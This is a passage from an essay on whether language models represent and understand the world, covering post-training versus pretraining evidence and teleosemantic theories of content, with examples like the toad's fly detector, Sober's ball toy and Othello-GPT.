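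Human reasoning has similar quirks, and some of them may come from evolution. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, but usually only about one person in ten gets it. Most people do much better when the rule is that only adults may drink beer and the cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. They check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, which is logically the same answer.

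Leda Cosmides argued that selection equipped people to catch cheats rather than to apply logic in general. Others think the second version is easier because it is more familiar, or because it makes clearer what would count as a violation. If Cosmides is right, the puzzle is a good parallel to the cipher, because in both cases accuracy depends on the subject matter when it should depend only on the form of the problem.

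The cipher results suggest that GPT-4's decoding ability was much less general than its best answers implied. They don't show that it can't decode, just as people's errors on Wason's card task don't show that people can't reason. McCoy and colleagues similarly say, in the models' favour, that it is remarkable for a next-word predictor to decode such messages at all.

### What post-training adds

Most people know language models only as post-trained chatbots. How much of a chatbot's ability comes from pretraining depends on the task. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), base models do almost as well as the best post-trained models on tests that mainly require knowledge, but much worse on hard mathematics and on following instructions.

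Post-training might close these gaps by adding abilities or by making existing ones reliable. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that it can only make reliable the abilities a model acquired in pretraining. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes some evidence for this. In the research it covers, models trained by reinforcement learning easily beat their base models on a single attempt, but often lost the advantage when both had enough attempts. For example, a base model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning may mostly raise the success rate on a single attempt, from 5 percent to something like 80 percent in this example.

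Succeeding once in twenty attempts is a weak ability, though, and some of those successes could be luck. The claim that pretraining sets a ceiling also looks too strong. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers skipped pretraining and trained networks with random initial weights directly on a very large number of worked examples. One network with 14 billion weights solved 51 percent of the problems on a programming test. The pretrained base model of the same size solved at most 9 percent without post-training, and a model that had both kinds of training solved 60 percent.

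That result is a problem for the view that a chatbot's programming skill comes from its pretraining. But it isn't evidence against prediction, because training on worked examples is also next-token prediction, only on a narrower and more useful set of texts.

Pretraining still affects what post-training can achieve. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model pretrained only on mathematical solutions without mistakes. It hadn't learned to correct errors, and a short period of post-training couldn't teach it to. Retraining the whole model worked only when it took about as long as pretraining. The same paper says that reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly sharpens methods the base model already has, but can add to them if it goes on long enough. *Primitives and Paths* proposes that the effect depends on what the base model could do beforehand, so it may vary between models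 and tasks.

So when a reasoning model of 2026 solves a difficult problem, the solution doesn't show how much of the ability came from pretraining. Researchers would have to give the same problem to the base model to find out, but the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't generally release the base models of their leading systems.

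## What the internal states are for and what they are about

Probes and interventions can show that a network carries information about an Othello board and uses that information. They don't show that its internal states are about the board, because the same states also carry information about the list of moves. Philosophers have long argued over similar cases in animals. According to one popular family of theories, what a state is about depends on what natural selection favoured it for. These theories create a problem for anyone who defends language models by comparing their training with evolution, because pretraining favours whatever helps to predict tokens, so perhaps a model's states are only ever about tokens.

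If a model's internal states were all about tokens, it could understand at most text, which would weaken the possibility claim. The counterexample claim would still hold, since nobody doubts that humans think about the world.

### Error and function

A representation can be mistaken, unlike smoke, which carries information about fire simply because fires cause smoke. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of neurons in the visual cortex that fire in response to edges. Some of these neurons also fire in response to Kanizsa's triangle, an illusion in which three notched discs make people see the edges of a white triangle that isn't there. If a state were about whatever it carries information about, the neurons' firing would be about "an edge or a Kanizsa figure" and could never be wrong.

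Teleosemantic theories explain error in terms of function. A heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped past animals survive and so explains why there are still hearts. Hearts also thump, which is useful to doctors, but thumping isn't their function because it didn't help past animals survive. A heart that stops pumping fails to perform its function, even though nobody designed it. Similarly, the neurons' function is to detect edges, because detecting edges helped past animals, so they misrepresent when they fire in response to the illusion. Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (2017) developed two of the main versions.

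### What the toad's detector detects

The standard test case is the toad, which snaps when certain cells in its visual system respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with such cells caught more flies and left more offspring, so the cells' activity has a function. But philosophers disagree about whether the activity represents a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing.

The answers differ over what counts as a mistake. A toad will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. This is an error if the toad's state is about food. If the state is about small, dark, moving things, the toad saw correctly, and the pellet just happened not to be food. The other two answers differ over a poisoned fly, since snapping at one is an error if the state is about food but not if it is about flies.

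Neander thinks the state represents a small, dark, moving object, partly because biologists need this kind of description to explain what toads do. Toads snap at a strip of cardboard that moves lengthwise, like a worm, but mostly ignore the same strip when it moves upright. Saying that the toad detects food doesn't explain the difference. Millikan instead starts from what uses the state, here the snapping and digestion. Snapping helped the toad's ancestors only when there was food at the end of the tongue, so on her view the state is about food.

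The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought selection couldn't settle what a toad's internal state is about. Where toads evolved, small, dark, moving things were usually flies, so a toad that hunted flies would have eaten the same meals as one that hunted small, dark, moving things.

### Green balls and small balls

In 1984 the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* from selection *for*, which answers part of Fodor's point. He described a toy containing balls of several sizes and a series of shelves whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. All the smallest balls are green, and when a child shakes the toy, only green balls reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness, because balls get through the holes by being small. If one of the smallest balls were painted red, it would still reach the bottom. So even when two properties always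 occur together, it can be clear which one made the difference.

Sober's distinction excludes many strange answers about what the toad evolved to detect. If most of the flies in a marsh hatched on its north bank, the toads there still didn't evolve a detector of things from the north bank. But the distinction doesn't decide between food and small, dark, moving things, because both made a difference. The toad's ancestors caught flies because they responded to small, dark, moving things, and they left more offspring because flies are food. These are links in one causal chain, and the distinction doesn't provide a rule for choosing between them.

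The distinction also helps interpret experiments on models. The latitudes that a probe reads from Llama 2 may be like the green of the balls, a by-product of selection for something else, such as predicting which cities people mention together. The purpose of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count is clearer, because deleting it mainly harms the prediction of line breaks.

The string "@@" is a counterpart to the lead pellet, since it can disrupt the model's counting where it should have no effect. A teleosemanticist can call this a misrepresentation of the line's length. Someone closer to Fodor could reply that the state was always about the distance from the last line break or "@@", and that it was accurate.

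### Whether training gives states functions

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives functions to a model's weights much as natural selection gives functions to organs. On their view, the weights' function is to reduce prediction error. They don't think it matters that mutations are random and weight updates are not, because both processes provide a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it.

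This seems right. In selected-effects theories, a trait's function depends on why the trait is still there, not on how it first arose. Hearts would still be for pumping blood even if mutations had tended to be helpful.

A harder problem is whether gradient descent retains mechanisms for their effects, since it changes a weight before anything has tested the result. Mechanisms that last through training probably do so because they help lower the loss. Training revisits the same weights many thousands of times, so if one step damages a useful mechanism, the loss rises and later steps tend to repair it. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so mechanisms that don't help lower the loss tend to fade.

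Pretraining also has no population of networks that reproduce, and a strict theory might attribute functions only to things that get copied. That restriction would make it hard for learning of any kind to create functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the more common view that selection-like learning within one individual's life can create functions too.

### Tokens and offspring

Goldstein and Levinstein's wording seems to raise the worry that if the function of the weights is to reduce prediction error, then the states they produce are only about tokens.

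The same reasoning gives an absurd result for the toad. Selection kept the toad's detector only because it increased the number of offspring, so the detector's state would have to be about offspring. A toad that snapped at a real fly, swallowed it and then died before breeding would therefore have misperceived something. Reproduction explains why the detector persisted, but the detector helped toads reproduce by tracking something else. Likewise, a state that lowers the prediction loss needn't be about the loss or the next token.

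A model's internal state might still be about text rather than the world. But in the earlier travel forum example, a model predicts better if it tracks whether the bridge is open, because the bridge's condition affects both the posts it has read and the posts it has to predict. Similarly, the fly causes a pattern of light on the toad's retina and is also the toad's meal, so using the light to track the fly helps the toad eat. In both cases, the state is useful because what it tracks, the bridge or the fly, connects the input to the successful result.

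But a fly feeds a toad whatever anybody thinks about it, while a bridge affects a forum only through what people write. As with the medical book from 1750, the best prediction follows the writers' opinion even when they are wrong. The state may therefore be about that opinion rather than the bridge itself.

Popular errors are the clearest cases. Many people have written that a goldfish remembers things for only three seconds, though experiments show that goldfish remember for months. A base model that completes this claim with "three seconds" may have a false representation of goldfish or a true representation of what people say about them, and pretraining rewards the two equally. Sober's test favours the second reading, because the loss depended on what people wrote, and different facts about goldfish would have changed it only by changing the text.

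For most subjects, though, people would have written different text if the facts had been different. If Lyon were on the coast, people would have written about its beaches. The facts therefore affect the loss indirectly, through what people write. So the worry about text is serious where writers don't check the facts, but much less so where they do.

### Which kinds of training can fix reference

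Coelho Mollo and Millière have made the most detailed attempt to say when a model's states are about the world. They start from a problem that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can keep looking up strings of characters and finding more strings without ever learning what any of them mean. Harnad had in mind programs that manipulate symbols. Language models manipulate vectors, but the same problem arises if those vectors are connected only to other vectors.

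They find five things that people call "grounding" in discussions of this problem. Four of them connect words to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to what speakers agree on in conversation, or to a store of knowledge. These mainly connect representations to further representations, which leaves open how any representation connects to the world. Only the fifth, which they call referential grounding, answers Harnad. It is the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that this is the kind that matters but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

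Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think models meet the first condition because a causal chain runs from things in the world, such as cats, through the people who wrote the training text, to the models' states.

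The second condition is harder. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from any ultimate functions that it performs by predicting tokens, such as describing the world correctly. (These terms don't match Mayr's proximate and ultimate causes, because here both are functions.) The standard of success for predicting tokens is internal to language. The researchers' best candidate for a standard that involves the world is post-training in which human raters prefer factually accurate answers. States that help the model give accurate answers persist because of the facts they track, so the model misrepresents when it gets those facts wrong. The states can be about those facts even if the model gets them wrong quite often, just as a rabbit's state can be about foxes even though most of the rustles it flees from are harmless.

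Raters can reward only what they believe to be accurate, so the goldfish problem arises here too. A rater who has heard that goldfish forget everything in three seconds will prefer an answer that includes this claim. Developers can reduce the problem by having raters look things up, and a child whose parents are sometimes wrong about fish can still think about fish. But on a theory that derives content from selection, it matters whether training favoured the truth or the raters' opinion, and over many questions it favoured both.

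Checkable rewards seem better in this respect, at least for mathematics and software. A program passes or fails its tests regardless of what anyone expected, so states that help a model write working programs persist partly because of how programs actually run.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a robot arm can add to what a language model's internal states are about only if it becomes part of the model's history of selection. In Google's SayCan system, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and a separate controller moves the robot. Nothing that happens to the robot changes the language model's weights, so on their account the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Training on successful actions, as in RT-2, can add something.

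Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative case for pretraining alone. Their argument, like the one for a subway map, is that tracking situations takes less storage than tracking every way to describe them, so training will favour states that track situations. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose states seem to have the function of tracking the board. This example answers the worry about tokens well, but it is a rather special case. A program generated the games without any discs or boards, so the states are at most about positions in an abstract game. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to fix reference only in limited domains.

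Their suggestion about learning from a prompt is harder to accept. When a prompt pairs colour names with colour codes, what counts as success depends on the colours, and they think that internal states could acquire a function while the model reads the prompt. They cite research suggesting that transformers process such examples in a way that resembles gradient descent. But the model's weights stay fixed during this process, so it is unclear what plays the role of selection.

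### When the selection changes

The argument from post-training assumes that functions can change. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber defend this with the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy. They also note that nobody calls a language model "just a number cruncher", although crunching numbers is all the hardware does. They explain that engineers made it a word predictor by adjusting the number crunching until it predicted words. By the same reasoning, engineers who then adjust the word predictor until it gives good advice have made it an adviser.

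A change of function changes what counts as failure. When a base model continues the worksheet of a pupil who forgets to carry, 32 is a good answer to 27 + 15, but it is a bad answer from a chatbot that developers have trained to tutor children.

However, teleosemantics needs particular states to have functions, and Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue about whole models. When people bred wolves into guard dogs, the animal acquired a new function, but its kidneys kept their old one. Post-training may likewise make a model more helpful and polite while leaving its representation of goldfish unchanged. On their account, that representation would have a new use but not a new function, like WD-40.

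WD-40 may be a less clear case than they suggest. If most customers buy it for squeaky hinges, those sales are a large part of why shops still stock it. On a selected-effects theory, a thing's function depends on why it persists, so WD-40 could have acquired the function of lubricating without any change to the formula. Biologists think something similar happened with feathers, which probably kept animals warm before they helped any to fly.

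So post-training might also give an old state a new function without altering it, provided that the training would have restored the state if it had been damaged. A state that survives only because no gradient happened to affect it would not gain a new function. Researchers could partly test this by deleting a state and checking whether the model gets less reward on the questions used in post-training.

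### Content and comprehension

Even if a model's states are about the world, the model may not understand it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that content isn't enough for understanding. Neurons that detect edges represent edges but don't understand them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reasonably asks what successful grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding supplies the representations that understanding requires. To understand goldfish in the working sense, a system must have representations of goldfish and use them flexibly. Teleosemantics is a theory of the representations and explains little about their flexible use.

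Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities an organism can have without understanding why they work. Termites build ventilated mounds, though no termite has a plan of the mound. If selection usually produces abilities of this kind, the comparison with evolution might lead us to expect next-token prediction to produce models that are very capable but don't understand why their abilities work.

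Dennett's scale begins with Darwinian creatures, whose behaviour is fixed by natural selection before birth. Skinnerian creatures learn from reward, Popperian creatures try out actions in their heads before acting, and Gregorian creatures think with tools made by others, above all language. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro suggest that language models are Darwinian creatures that evolved in an environment made by Gregorian ones. They doubt that recent reasoning models have reached the Popperian level.

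Dennett's lowest level, the Darwinian creature, doesn't fit very well, because such a creature can't change its behaviour in response to its own experience, whereas a pretrained transformer can work out an unfamiliar shop's prices from a few receipts. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had two possible rhymes active before it wrote the line that led to one of them. That is more than a spider needs to spin a web, though it isn't the same as testing a plan and rejecting it. Dennett also thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of competences, so on his view, showing that a model's abilities are competences wouldn't show that it comprehends nothing.

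Philosophers also disagree about whether history should matter at all. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to assemble an exact copy of him, which walks home and carries on with his work. On teleosemantic theories, the copy's states are about nothing, at least to begin with, because selection never favoured them for anything. Some philosophers think this refutes the theories, while most teleosemanticists accept the conclusion. A similar case for language models is a file of random numbers that happens to match the weights of a trained model. On these theories, only the trained model would have states with content, even though both would give the same answers by the same internal steps.

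The working sense of representation doesn't depend on where a state came from. By that standard, the random file would represent as much as the trained model does. Anyone who prefers this standard can't argue from the training objective alone that a model's states are about tokens. But they still need a way to choose what a state represents from the many things it carries information about, which selection was supposed to provide.

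A state may also be about something that people have no word for. The toad presumably has no concept of a fly, or of food in general, and its state may be about something like "snappable thing". In a later summary of their view, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states could be partly or wholly "alien", because its training and its criteria for success are so unlike ours. Othello-GPT, which sorts discs into "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, is a mild example.
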